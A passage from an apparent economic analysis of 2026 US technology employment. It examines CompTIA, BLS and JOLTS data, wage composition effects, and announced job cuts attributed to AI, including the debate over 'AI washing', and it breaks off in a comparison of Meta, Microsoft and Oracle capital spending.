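CompTIA publishes its analysis on the day of the jobs report. It takes employment at technology companies from the establishment survey, employment in technology occupations from the household survey, and counts of job postings from Lightcast, a firm that collects and analyses job advertisements.

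CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) reports opposite changes in the first two sources for August. Technology occupations gained 86,000 workers, while technology companies cut about 14,700 jobs, according to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers. CompTIA suggested that recent layoffs at US technology firms might explain the cuts.

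On October 2, the day of the September jobs report, CompTIA (2026) announced that employer demand for technology workers, measured by job postings, had reached a three-year high. Employers posted 272,040 new openings in September, 16 percent more than a year earlier, according to the press release as reprinted by Targeted News Service. For October, CompTIA reported gains of 7,200 jobs at technology companies and 26,000 in technology occupations, in a release also reprinted by Targeted News Service. On December 4, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported that employers had added technology workers again in November.

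The monthly changes at technology companies are too small to mean much. The margin of error for a monthly change in the information sector is about 15,000 jobs, and the group of industries CompTIA counts is nearly twice as large. October's gain also came largely from factories, if CompTIA's figures match the official ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 7,000 new jobs that month in computer and electronic product manufacturing, a slightly wider group than the one CompTIA uses. The direction is clearer over a full year. The industries on CompTIA's list, with software publishers added, lost roughly 80,000 jobs, or 1.6 percent, between October 2025 and October 2026, according to official figures.

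CompTIA has a commercial interest in good news about technology careers, because people who expect to find a job are more likely to pay for a certification. It reports bad months under gloomy headlines, but when one measure rises and another falls, its headline tends to feature the one that rose. CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) covers July, when technology companies gained 3,700 jobs and technology occupations lost 26,000. The next month, technology companies lost jobs and technology occupations gained them, and the headline led with occupations.

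### Noise in the monthly figures

The occupation figures change far more from month to month than real employment plausibly could. In March 2026, CompTIA (2026) found a loss of 118,000 technology workers. For April it found a gain of 260,000, as Georgia CEO's *New Tech Job Postings Hit Three-Year High* (2026) reported, although technology companies shed about 6,300 jobs that month. These are the changes for five months of the year:

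| Month in 2026 | Technology companies | Technology occupations |
|---|---|---|
| March | −15,000 | −118,000 |
| April | −6,300 | +260,000 |
| July | +3,700 | −26,000 |
| August | −14,700 | +86,000 |
| October | +7,200 | +26,000 |

The gains of 86,000 in August and 26,000 in October do not show that technology employment grew, mainly because the household survey's sample is too small. A monthly change in total employment must be about 650,000 to be statistically significant. The threshold is lower for a smaller group, but not in proportion to the group's size, because the sampling error of a count is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the group's share of the adult population. That share is 0.593 for all employed people and about 0.024 for technology workers, which lowers the threshold by about two-thirds, to around 200,000 workers.

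CompTIA also uses occupation figures that are not seasonally adjusted, while its figures for technology companies are. Some of the contrast between the two in August may therefore be seasonal. CompTIA (2025) reported the same pattern a year earlier, when the number of technology workers rose by 247,000 in August 2025 while technology companies cut jobs. It said such swings would smooth out over the year, and they did. CompTIA estimates that net tech employment fell by 33,624 in 2025 as a whole. The most extreme example is from October 2023, when CompTIA's *New workers added by tech companies and adjacent employers* reported a one-month gain of 483,000, equal to about 7 percent of today's technology workforce.

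CompTIA's occupation totals are sums of official household-survey estimates, so the household survey is not an independent check on them. The yearly BLS survey of employers, which covers the number of workers in each occupation, would be a better check. It has a much larger sample, but its estimates for 2026 will not appear until 2027. Until then, the safest reading is that technology employment changed little in 2025 and may have grown somewhat in 2026.

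### Postings and hires

The three-year high in September was barely higher than the one CompTIA had announced in May. New postings for technology jobs developed as follows, with the August figure calculated from CompTIA's statement that 42 percent of nearly 600,000 active postings were new:

| Month | New postings |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 217,238 |
| January 2026 | 220,420 |
| April 2026 | 271,483 |
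| July 2026 | almost 260,000 |
| August 2026 | about 250,000 |
| September 2026 | 272,040 |

The increase took place between January and April, and postings have been roughly level since. September exceeded April by only 557.

Later revisions make comparisons with the previous year uncertain. A 16 percent increase to 272,040 implies about 234,500 new postings in September 2025. But CompTIA's *Tech hiring intent unexpectedly increases in October* described October 2025's 217,238 new postings as the highest in twelve months, so the September 2025 figure must originally have been lower than that. CompTIA has probably revised it upward by at least 17,000 since then. CompTIA warns in its footnotes that both its employment and its postings data may be revised.

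A job posting may not lead to a hire, because the employer can withdraw it, fill the job from within, or leave it up to collect applications. In August, 58 percent of active postings were left over from earlier months. New hires also often replace people who left. If each of September's 272,040 postings had created an additional job, a year at that pace would have added more than 3 million technology workers, half the existing number. In March, postings rose for the third month in a row while the household survey showed a large fall in technology employment. CompTIA nevertheless calls new postings "hiring activity" in its July release, so the same phrase in the title of its December release may also refer to postings.

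Other sources also show that postings rose, but they suggest that postings remain below their early 2020 level. HR Dive reports that technology postings on Dice, a job site for technology workers, were 23 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. On Indeed, a general job site, technology postings in July 2025 were 36 percent below their level in early 2020, according to Fortune (2025). If postings on Indeed had since grown by 23 percent, as they did on Dice, they would still be about a fifth below that level. CompTIA's three-year high is compatible with this because its comparison starts in autumn 2023, after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

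The kind of technology work on offer has also changed. On Dice, postings with AI in the job title rose 173 percent over the year, while postings for software development fell 22 percent. AI specialists are still a small group. CompTIA counted nearly 14,000 postings for AI and machine-learning skills in July, compared with 46,082 for software developers. Demand for technology workers comes mostly from outside the information sector. In May, employers in professional, scientific and technical services posted 77,799 technology openings, compared with 20,063 in information and media.

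### Whether information workers moved to other industries

Wolf Richter, who runs Wolf Street, wrote on December 4 that many of the information sector's workers had "shifted to work locations with a different NAICS code", where they did similar work. He gave no data for this, but if he is right, much of the sector's decline would be a change in industry classification rather than a loss of work.

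Testing it requires records that follow individuals. The household survey does this to some extent. It interviews the same households for four months and again for four months a year later, and asks about both industry and occupation, but its sample is too small. If households average two adults, each adult in the survey represents about 2,300 people, so the sample includes fewer than 1,300 information workers. A 4 percent fall in the sector amounts to about 50 of them, and the survey can follow at most half of its households from one year to the next. The Census Bureau's Job-to-Job Flows use state wage records to track nearly all employees from one employer to another. They show changes of industry well, but they do not include occupation and are published too late to cover most of 2026.

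Employment in the industries these workers might have moved to gives only indirect and mixed evidence of where they went. Professional and business services gained 197,000 jobs in the year to November, according to Richter's figures, and many of those jobs could have gone to former information workers. But computer systems design, the part of that group where a programmer would most easily find similar work, lost 25,600 jobs in the year to October. Financial activities, which include banks and insurers, lost 103,000 in the year to November. Makers of computers and semiconductors added 11,700.

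These net changes do not rule out the moves Richter describes, because a shrinking industry still hires to replace people who leave, and some of those hires may come from the information sector. The occupation data would not show such moves. If the sector lost about 34,000 technology workers and all of them found similar jobs elsewhere, total technology employment would not change, and the flow would be far too small to stand out from the survey's monthly noise. Some workers have surely moved in this way, but the claim that many have is unsupported. It is least plausible for film crews and television staff, whose work has few close equivalents in other industries.

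### Unemployment among technology workers and in the sector

Many of the sector's former workers have not found new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the information sector's unemployment rate at 6.4 percent in October 2026, compared with 3.9 percent for the whole country, both without seasonal adjustment. In a sector with 2.73 million jobs, a 6.4 percent rate means about 187,000 unemployed people, compared with about 111,000 at the national rate.

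Technology workers are doing much better when measured by unemployment. Their unemployment rate was 3.1 percent in August, up from 2.8 percent in July, according to Channel Dive (2026), a trade publication for technology resellers. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring* reported a rate of 4 percent for November 2025. The rate was 3.5 percent in April.

Both rates are based on small numbers of people. By the same estimate of 2,300 people per adult interviewed, the survey includes about 90 unemployed technology workers and 80 unemployed information-sector workers in a typical month. The margin of error is therefore about half a percentage point for technology workers and one point for the information sector. The rise between July and August could be chance. The fall since November 2025 is probably too large to be chance, though some of it may be seasonal. The gap between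 the information sector and the country as a whole is also probably too large to be chance.

The two rates differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. By the rough estimate above, seven out of eight technology workers are outside the information sector, and most of the sector's employees do other kinds of work, such as film production, broadcasting, sales and telephone-line repair. Film crews are often out of work between projects. The low overall rate for technology workers could also hide a much higher rate among those who worked in the information sector. If their rate were 6.4 percent, the same as the whole sector's, and the rate for other technology workers were about 2.6 percent, the overall rate would still be 3.1 percent.

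BLS classifies unemployed people by the industry and occupation of their last job, which adds to the difference. Workers laid off from a sector therefore count toward its unemployment rate until they find work or stop looking, while the number of employed people in the calculation shrinks. The technology figures exclude a laid-off programmer who now works as a delivery driver, as well as a graduate who has never had a job. The rate for technology workers can therefore fall even if technology jobs are hard to find.

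Technology jobs appear to be harder to find than would be expected from technology workers' 3.1 percent unemployment rate. In October 2023, their rate was 2.1 percent and the national rate was 3.9 percent. By August 2026, the national rate had risen only to 4.1 percent, so the gap had narrowed by almost half. Daniel Zhao, Glassdoor's chief economist, told Channel Dive that the technology sector was still shedding jobs and that opportunities there were probably worse than in the 2008 crisis. He put the sector's employment in July at 4 percent below its 2022 peak, a much smaller fall than the information sector's 12 percent.

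## Layoffs, missing hires and the pay of those who remain

The information sector lost a net 119,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Employers may have laid off far more people than that and hired others, or laid off few and left vacancies unfilled. National turnover figures suggest that weak hiring accounts for much of the loss, but they cannot confirm this for the information sector. Average hourly pay in the sector rose by more than 4 percent over the same year, so employers' total wage payments hardly fell.

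### How employment falls without layoffs

Employment changes by the difference between the people who join payrolls and those who leave them:

*change in employment = hires − quits − layoffs and discharges − other separations*

Discharges are firings for cause. Other separations are mostly retirements, deaths and transfers to another location.

Suppose 20 people quit a firm of 100 in a year and the firm hires 16. It ends the year with 96 employees without laying anyone off, which economists call attrition. At a second firm of 100, 20 people also quit, but the firm lays off 10 and hires 26, so it ends with 96 as well. Both firms shrank by 4 percent, about as much as the information sector did, but only the second would appear in a list of layoffs.

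The official data on hires, quits and layoffs come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 5.1 million hires, 3.1 million quits and 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in the whole economy in July 2026, or about 3.2, 2.0 and 1.1 percent of total payroll employment.

At these rates, the information sector would have about 90,000 hires, 54,000 quits and 30,000 layoffs a month. Its net loss averaged 10,000 jobs a month. Starting from stable employment, employers could have produced that loss by cutting hires by 11 percent or by raising layoffs by a third. Even at the national layoff rate, they would lay off around 360,000 people a year, three times the net loss, so adding up the layoffs that companies announce cannot explain the net figure. The sector's actual turnover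 rates probably differ from the national ones, but they would have to be very different to change this conclusion.

### Fewer hires or more layoffs

The next table compares recent months with approximate monthly averages for 2019 and 2022. All figures are for the whole economy, in millions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the November figures on January 7 and the February figures on March 31.

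| | Job openings | Hires | Quits | Layoffs and discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 average | about 7 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2022 average | about 11 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| November 2025 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| February 2026 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| July 2026 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

How much of the slowdown in job growth comes from layoffs depends on the starting year. Between 2022 and July 2026, monthly hires fell by 1.3 million and quits fell by 1.1 million. Employers have fewer positions to refill when fewer people leave, so most of the drop in hiring was matched by the drop in quits. Layoffs rose by 0.3 million, slightly more than the 0.2 million drop in hiring that was not matched by lower quits. Compared with 2019, hires are down by 0.7 million and quits by 0.4 million, but layoffs are also a little lower, so they explain none of the slowdown since then.

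The better baseline seems to be 2019 rather than 2022, when layoffs were unusually low while employers were struggling to find staff. The national figures therefore point to weak hiring. But the information sector has less than 2 percent of all jobs, so a wave of layoffs there would barely show in the total.

Two facts suggest that the sector's employers laid people off as well as leaving vacancies open. One is the sector's high unemployment rate, although some of that unemployment is normal in the film industry. The other is that the number of managers and supervisors fell by 7 percent over the year, compared with 3 percent for other employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A general hiring freeze would probably reduce the number of managers more slowly than that of their staff, because managers tend to change jobs less often. The drop in managers is still weak evidence of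 layoffs, since a company can also shrink its management by not replacing those who retire.

JOLTS samples too few workplaces to show reliably how much of a single month's job loss in this sector came from layoffs and how much from missing hires. It covers about 21,000 workplaces. The establishment survey covers 622,000, and its margin of error for a monthly change in the sector is still about 15,000 jobs. JOLTS totals over a year are more reliable. JOLTS also counts hires and separations over a calendar month, while the establishment survey compares one mid-month pay period with the next, so the two may not agree in any given month.

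### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the total of about 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (summarised by Irwin and Brown, 2026, in *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). The report states that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing their jobs. Its publishers are the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded.

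"White-collar" appears to refer to industries here, not occupations. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, that covered finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These industries had 31.91 million jobs in September 2026 in the official figures, which matches the total in the November report. If the report uses the same group, its total includes about a million jobs in security services and 2.3 million in cleaning, landscaping and other services to buildings.

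White-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its projected path. About 700,000 of that gap is an actual decline since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added since then if employment had followed the projection. The information sector has less than a tenth of white-collar jobs but lost around 300,000 in this period, more than two-fifths of the decline.

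An employment total also does not show whether people lost jobs or were never hired, so the gap alone does not support the report's statement about layoffs. The statement is still plausible. A fall of 700,000 over three and a half years is about 17,000 a month. At the national quit rate, more than 600,000 people a month would quit jobs in these industries, so employers could have made the whole reduction by replacing slightly fewer of them.

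The size of the gap depends heavily on which years define normal growth:

| Years used for the trend | Missing jobs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | 1.5 million | Irwin and Brown |
| 2010–2019 | 2.3 million | Axios |
| 2015–2019 | 3 million | Levanon |

The last estimate comes from Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs*. The three estimates are not strictly comparable, because they end at different dates and Levanon's includes real estate. But they probably differ mainly because of the 2008–2009 recession. A trend that starts in 2005 includes the recession, while one that starts in 2010 or 2015 covers only years of recovery and expansion. From 2010 to 2019, these industries added 569,000 jobs a year.

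Such a pace could not have continued indefinitely. In *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), Hobijn and Şahin made this argument about an earlier estimate that total employment was more than five million below trend. Before the pandemic, employers could grow quickly partly because unemployment was falling. Extending the trend assumes that unemployment would keep falling, although by 2019 few unemployed people were left to hire. The objection applies most strongly to the trends that start in 2010 and 2015, and less to the Burning Glass report's longer trend.

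Whether the information sector alone is missing any jobs depends on the trend line's starting year. A straight line through the sector's 2010 and 2019 employment levels gives about 2.98 million jobs in 2026, roughly 250,000 more than the sector has. A line through the 2001 and 2019 levels slopes downward and gives about 2.57 million, some 170,000 fewer than it has.

Levanon argues that without a structural change the gap would have narrowed as conditions stabilised, and that it has kept widening. But the gap is measured against a rising trend, so it widens in any year when employment grows more slowly than the trend, even if nothing new has gone wrong. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), published in June, put the average loss since April 2023 at 19,000 jobs a month, or about 700,000 in total by then. Official figures show that white-collar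 employment rose by about 53,000 in the year to October 2026, as gains in professional and business services outweighed losses in information and finance, but the number of missing jobs still grew because the trend rose faster.

The report's publishers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed to the gap. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but almost unchanged in the broader economy. This is consistent with weaker hiring, though postings don't measure how many people were hired.

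### Why average pay rose

Average hourly earnings in the information sector rose 5.2 percent in the year to August 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for all private employees. Human Resources Director interpreted this as a sign of "fewer, more senior roles". In the year to October, the sector's earnings rose 4.6 percent, from $53.27 to $55.70 an hour, while the average for all private employees again rose 3.1 percent.

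Average hourly pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if lower-paid workers leave. If ten workers earn $40 an hour and ten earn $70, the average is $55. If four of the $40 workers leave, the average rises 6.8 percent to $58.75. This composition effect would occur in the information sector if the jobs that disappeared paid less than the average.

Employment fell by 4.2 percent, so even if the lost jobs had paid nothing, their disappearance would have raised average pay by only 4.4 percent, slightly less than the actual increase. Some of those who stayed must therefore have received raises, unless employers also replaced many departing workers with better-paid ones. If the lost jobs paid about $36 an hour, two-thirds of the average, losing them would fully explain why average pay rose faster in the sector than in the private economy.

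It is uncertain whether the lost jobs paid that little, and the loss of managers suggests they paid more. The bureau's figures for nonsupervisory employees imply that managers and supervisors earned about $85 an hour in October 2025, compared with $43.75 for everyone else. Their share of the sector's jobs fell from 20.5 to 19.9 percent, which would have lowered average pay slightly. Nonsupervisory pay rose by 4.6 percent, the same as the overall average. The official figures therefore contradict the claim of "more senior roles" if it means more managers. The claim could still be true of nonsupervisory employees, for example if software companies kept experienced programmers and hired fewer beginners.

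Changes in the mix of industries can explain only a little of the rise in average pay. Software publishing, data processing and web search together grew from about 46 to 47 percent of the sector's jobs. Even if these industries paid $30 an hour more than the rest, the shift would have raised average pay by about half a percent.

Pay in the sector was also rising faster than elsewhere long before the recent job losses. The bureau's indexes of total hours and total payroll imply that hourly pay has risen by about 98 percent in the information sector since 2007 and 82 percent in the private economy, a difference of roughly half a percentage point a year. The gap in the latest year was larger than usual, at about one and a half points.

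### What employers saved on wages

The total payroll index combines the number of jobs, weekly hours and hourly pay. These changed as follows:

| Information sector | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| Average weekly hours | 37.3 | 37.0 | −0.8% |
| Average hourly earnings | $53.27 | $55.70 | +4.6% |
| Total hours (2007 = 100) | 97.2 | 92.4 | −4.9% |
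| Total payroll (2007 = 100) | 184.4 | 183.2 | −0.7% |

Employers paid for nearly 5 percent fewer hours of work, but higher hourly pay offset most of the saving. The sector's weekly payroll fell from about $5.67 billion to $5.63 billion, equivalent to about $1.8 billion a year on an annual wage bill of some $293 billion.

Employers saved considerably more compared with what they would have spent had they kept the 119,000 jobs. Those jobs would have added about $13 billion a year to the wage bill at the October 2026 average pay, or closer to $9 billion if they paid only two-thirds of that average. Most of this saving went to higher pay for the workers who remained.

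The composition effect helps explain why job cuts save less than their number suggests. In the example with twenty workers, the firm loses 20 percent of its staff but only 14.5 percent of its wage costs, because the workers who leave are lower paid. It is unclear from the sector's figures how much of the rise in average pay came from this effect and how much from ordinary raises, but the effect on total payroll is the same either way.

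The payroll index leaves out health insurance and other benefits, irregular bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay at many technology companies. Its small decline may disappear in February 2027, because the preliminary benchmark revision would raise the number of jobs by more in October 2026 than in October 2025. If average pay and hours stayed as reported, total payroll would then have risen by about 0.7 percent over the year instead of falling by that amount.

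## Job cuts attributed to AI and the money spent on it

US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts. That number is small compared with ordinary layoffs, and employers' stated reasons may differ from the actual causes. Companies are spending so much on AI equipment that savings on wages could cover only a small part of the cost. Most of the jobs this spending creates are outside the information sector.

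### What a cut "because of AI" can mean

Suppose a software company with 100 customer-support workers announces that it will cut 30 of them because of AI. A chatbot may already answer 30 percent of enquiries, so the company needs fewer people (replacement). The company may have just bought the chatbot and expect it to answer that share next year (anticipation). Or the cuts may have nothing to do with a chatbot, and the company wants to spend the 30 salaries on computer chips (reallocation). A count of AI-attributed job cuts would rise by 30 in all three cases.

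Different evidence would point to each:

| Meaning | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|
| Replacement | AI does a measurable share of the work before the cut, output holds up afterwards, and the jobs stay closed |
| Anticipation | The cut comes before the AI system works at scale, and the company later overloads the remaining staff or rehires |
| Reallocation | The cut includes jobs that AI cannot do, while spending on AI equipment rises |

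Few announcements contain enough detail to tell these apart. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, advises companies to define the problem AI should solve, then compare the results with those from their previous way of working. A company that had done this could show that AI had replaced workers, but without the comparison, outsiders have to rely on the company's own explanation.

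Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI as one of several reasons. It may replace some of those jobs with machines that already work and others with machines it hopes to have by then.

### The Challenger count

The most widely quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it publishes the number of job cuts US employers have announced, by industry and stated reason. It has listed AI as a reason since 2023.

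CME Group (2026), a futures exchange company that publishes guides to economic data, describes the count as a tally of company announcements that draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. According to CME Group, an announced cut can be a layoff, the closing of an unfilled position or a dropped hiring plan, and it may take effect immediately, later or never.

The 2026 totals below run through November. The overall total for job cuts comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the total attributed to AI comes from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Some of the other figures come from subtracting one cumulative total from the next.

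| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Total** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

The AI total was already 160 percent higher than in the first eleven months of 2025. AI was the leading reason given for job cuts for the third month in a row in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, and the firm reported a fourth month in June. In May, AI also became the leading reason for the year to date, passing "market and economic conditions".

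AI was still the most common reason employers gave for job cuts in 2026 through September, according to 李 (2026), *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken it, with 130,531 cuts, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article of December 4. That figure must run only through October, when the AI total was 121,401, because the AI total had reached 142,393 by the end of November. Employers attributed another 25,107 cuts to market conditions in November, which would bring that total to about 155,600.

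### Technology's part in the count

Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, 26 percent of the total and more than any other industry. In June their share was nearly a third, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, called technology "the epicenter of this year's cuts". Block, Snap and Atlassian are among the technology companies that have cited AI for large layoffs this year, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

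The published reports do not break down AI-attributed cuts by industry. In November, however, technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for all reasons combined, so at least 14,000 of the month's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, must have been in other industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions.

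A large part of November's AI total may come from Procter & Gamble. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790, up from 1,380. If Procter & Gamble's plan accounts for most of both increases, the highest AI total since May consists largely of jobs the company will cut gradually over four years.

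The technology cuts cannot be subtracted directly from employment in the information sector, because Challenger's categories differ from the official industries. Challenger counts media companies separately, with 6,305 cuts this year. The count of cuts also leaves out hiring by the same companies. In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts but also planned to hire 11,250 people, the most hires planned by any industry that month.

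### Goldman's count and the size of ordinary layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that they included only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink through attrition.

Challenger's total of AI-attributed layoffs since 2023 was about 193,000 at the end of October, within 8 percent of Goldman's. For October alone, Goldman counted about 1,200 and Challenger 1,265. The agreement suggests that neither count contains a large arithmetic error, but it is little help in judging whether AI caused the layoffs, because both counts rely on companies' own explanations and probably cover many of the same announcements.

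Employers in the whole economy lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The AI-attributed numbers look like this in comparison:

| AI-attributed cuts | Monthly average | Compared with 1.7 million layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman, May 2023 to October 2026 | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | about 12,900 | 0.8% |
| Challenger, May 2026 (record month) | 38,579 | 2.3% |

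Goldman's total for three and a half years equals less than four days of ordinary layoffs. About 197,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the last full week of September, according to 李. That was close to the lowest weekly number since 1969, but still more than all the AI-attributed cuts announced in the first eleven months of the year.

These percentages probably understate AI's part in layoffs, because most layoffs are never announced. Challenger counted about 63,000 cuts a month for all reasons, less than 4 percent of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in the official count. Nobody records whether AI played a part in the rest. Applying Challenger's 21 percent share to the official count would give a figure that is surely far too high, about 350,000 AI-related layoffs a month. Large companies make most of the announcements, while the official count includes restaurant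 workers, builders at the end of a project and people fired for poor performance. National layoffs are also no higher than in 2019.

AI-attributed cuts that are too small to notice in national data could still be important for a sector as small as information. If half of this year's AI-attributed cuts were at information-sector workplaces, they would come to about 6,500 a month. That is more than a fifth of the roughly 30,000 monthly layoffs the sector would have at the national layoff rate. The one-half share is only an assumption.

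### The case that companies misuse the label

Critics use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for cuts that a company would have made anyway. According to *Human Resources Director*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of this and pointed to over-hiring during the pandemic and a normal correction after a boom. He may be right, but OpenAI sells AI to employers and would benefit if the public did not blame AI for unemployment, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

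Companies have a motive to say that layoffs make room for AI, which can look like a strategy, rather than admit that they planned poorly and hired too many people. Executives also know that investors are interested in the subject. More than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US share index, that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together in their calls with investors, according to Lichtenberg.

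The announcements give some support to the accusation. Employers announced only slightly more cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2023, when the total was 686,860. One might expect a larger rise if AI were causing many additional layoffs. Employers attributed fewer than 17,000 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. Between 2023 and 2026, AI-attributed cuts therefore rose by at least 125,000, while cuts for all other reasons fell by at least 120,000. These changes are consistent with companies attributing to AI the kinds of layoffs they used to explain in other ways.

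It would also occur if the correction after the pandemic had mostly ended while AI began to replace workers, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing 2026 with 2025 is even less useful, because cuts to the federal workforce inflated the 2025 total.

The large swings during 2026 are harder to reconcile with steady replacement of workers. AI-attributed cuts fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, although AI systems did not become less capable in the meantime. The drop is partly because a few large companies can account for most of a month's cuts, and because summer is usually quiet. The monthly number seems to depend more on which companies made announcements than on how much work AI took over.

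Gartner, a company that advises business executives, found that only 1 percent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive, as Human Resources Director reports. It concluded that most companies that cite AI are cutting jobs before the expected gains arrive, and that some will probably have to rehire for those jobs.

Since March 2025, the form that larger employers in New York State must file before a mass layoff has included a box to tick if technological innovation or automation is a reason. According to press reports, none of the notices filed in 2025 had that box ticked. This suggests that few employers were willing to cite automation in an official document, but it does not prove that automation played no part. Some of them may speak more freely about AI to investors than to a government that could regulate or criticise them.

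### Replies to the accusation

Employers seldom blamed AI for job cuts in the first half of 2025, the period Gartner's 1 percent covers, so that estimate does not show that the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 are mislabelled. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for November 2025 puts the year's AI-attributed cuts at 54,694. About 37,000 of those came in October and November, which leaves roughly 17,000 for the first nine months. Even if all 17,000 had come in the first half, they would be only 2.3 percent of the 744,308 cuts announced by the end of June, which is not far from Gartner's estimate. Any gap between the estimate and employers' statements would have to be in the later cuts, when employers commonly cited AI. New York's forms from 2025 have the same limitation.

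The 1 percent also covers only cases where AI replaced workers. A company can honestly name AI as the reason for job cuts if it expects AI to do the work, even if the expectation proves wrong, or if it needs the money for AI equipment. CBS News (2026) reports that some technology companies say they are moving spending from labour to AI. Andy Challenger said in April that even where AI is not replacing the jobs, it is replacing the money for them.

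Announced cuts also leave out jobs that companies never filled because of AI. Goldman estimated with a model that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average of 5,000 a month in its count of announced layoffs. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a recent monthly effect and the second is an average over three and a half years. But if the model is roughly right, unannounced losses from AI could easily outweigh any exaggeration of AI's role in the announced cuts.

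Briggs, the Goldman economist, finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects employers to go on hiring and firing little for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If companies are waiting for a downturn, the small number of layoffs so far is weak evidence about how many jobs AI could do. AI washing would also be harder to detect in the next recession, when companies would have a reason to cut costs and could use AI for some of the work.

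Some writers think the lack of visible productivity gains suggests that companies are exaggerating. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more a day working than those who do not. This could mean that the remaining staff are doing the work of laid-off colleagues, which would be expected if companies had cut jobs too early. But longer hours do not show that AI users produce less per hour, and busy people may be more likely to use AI.

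Some AI washing seems very likely, but the evidence does not show how much. The strongest findings are from 2025, but most of the AI-attributed cuts are from 2026. The counts are a useful record of how employers explain layoffs but a poor measure of how many jobs AI has replaced.

### Meta, Microsoft and Oracle

Kumar names Meta, Oracle and Microsoft as companies that announced layoffs in recent months while redirecting investment towards AI. This description suggests that the companies cut jobs to free money for AI more than because AI had replaced the workers. Their accounts can be used to test whether the layoffs would save enough to help pay for that investment.

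The table below uses the companies' annual reports for their 2025 financial years, which ended in May for Oracle, June for Microsoft and December for Meta. AI spending was already rising quickly in those years. Capital expenditure means spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the equipment in them. Each cell gives the previous year's figure first.

| | Employees | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations, 2025 |
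|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 228,000 → 228,000 | $44 billion → $65 billion | $136 billion |
| Meta | 74,000 → 79,000 | $39 billion → $72 billion | $116 billion |
| Oracle | 159,000 → 162,000 | $7 billion → $21 billion | $21 billion |

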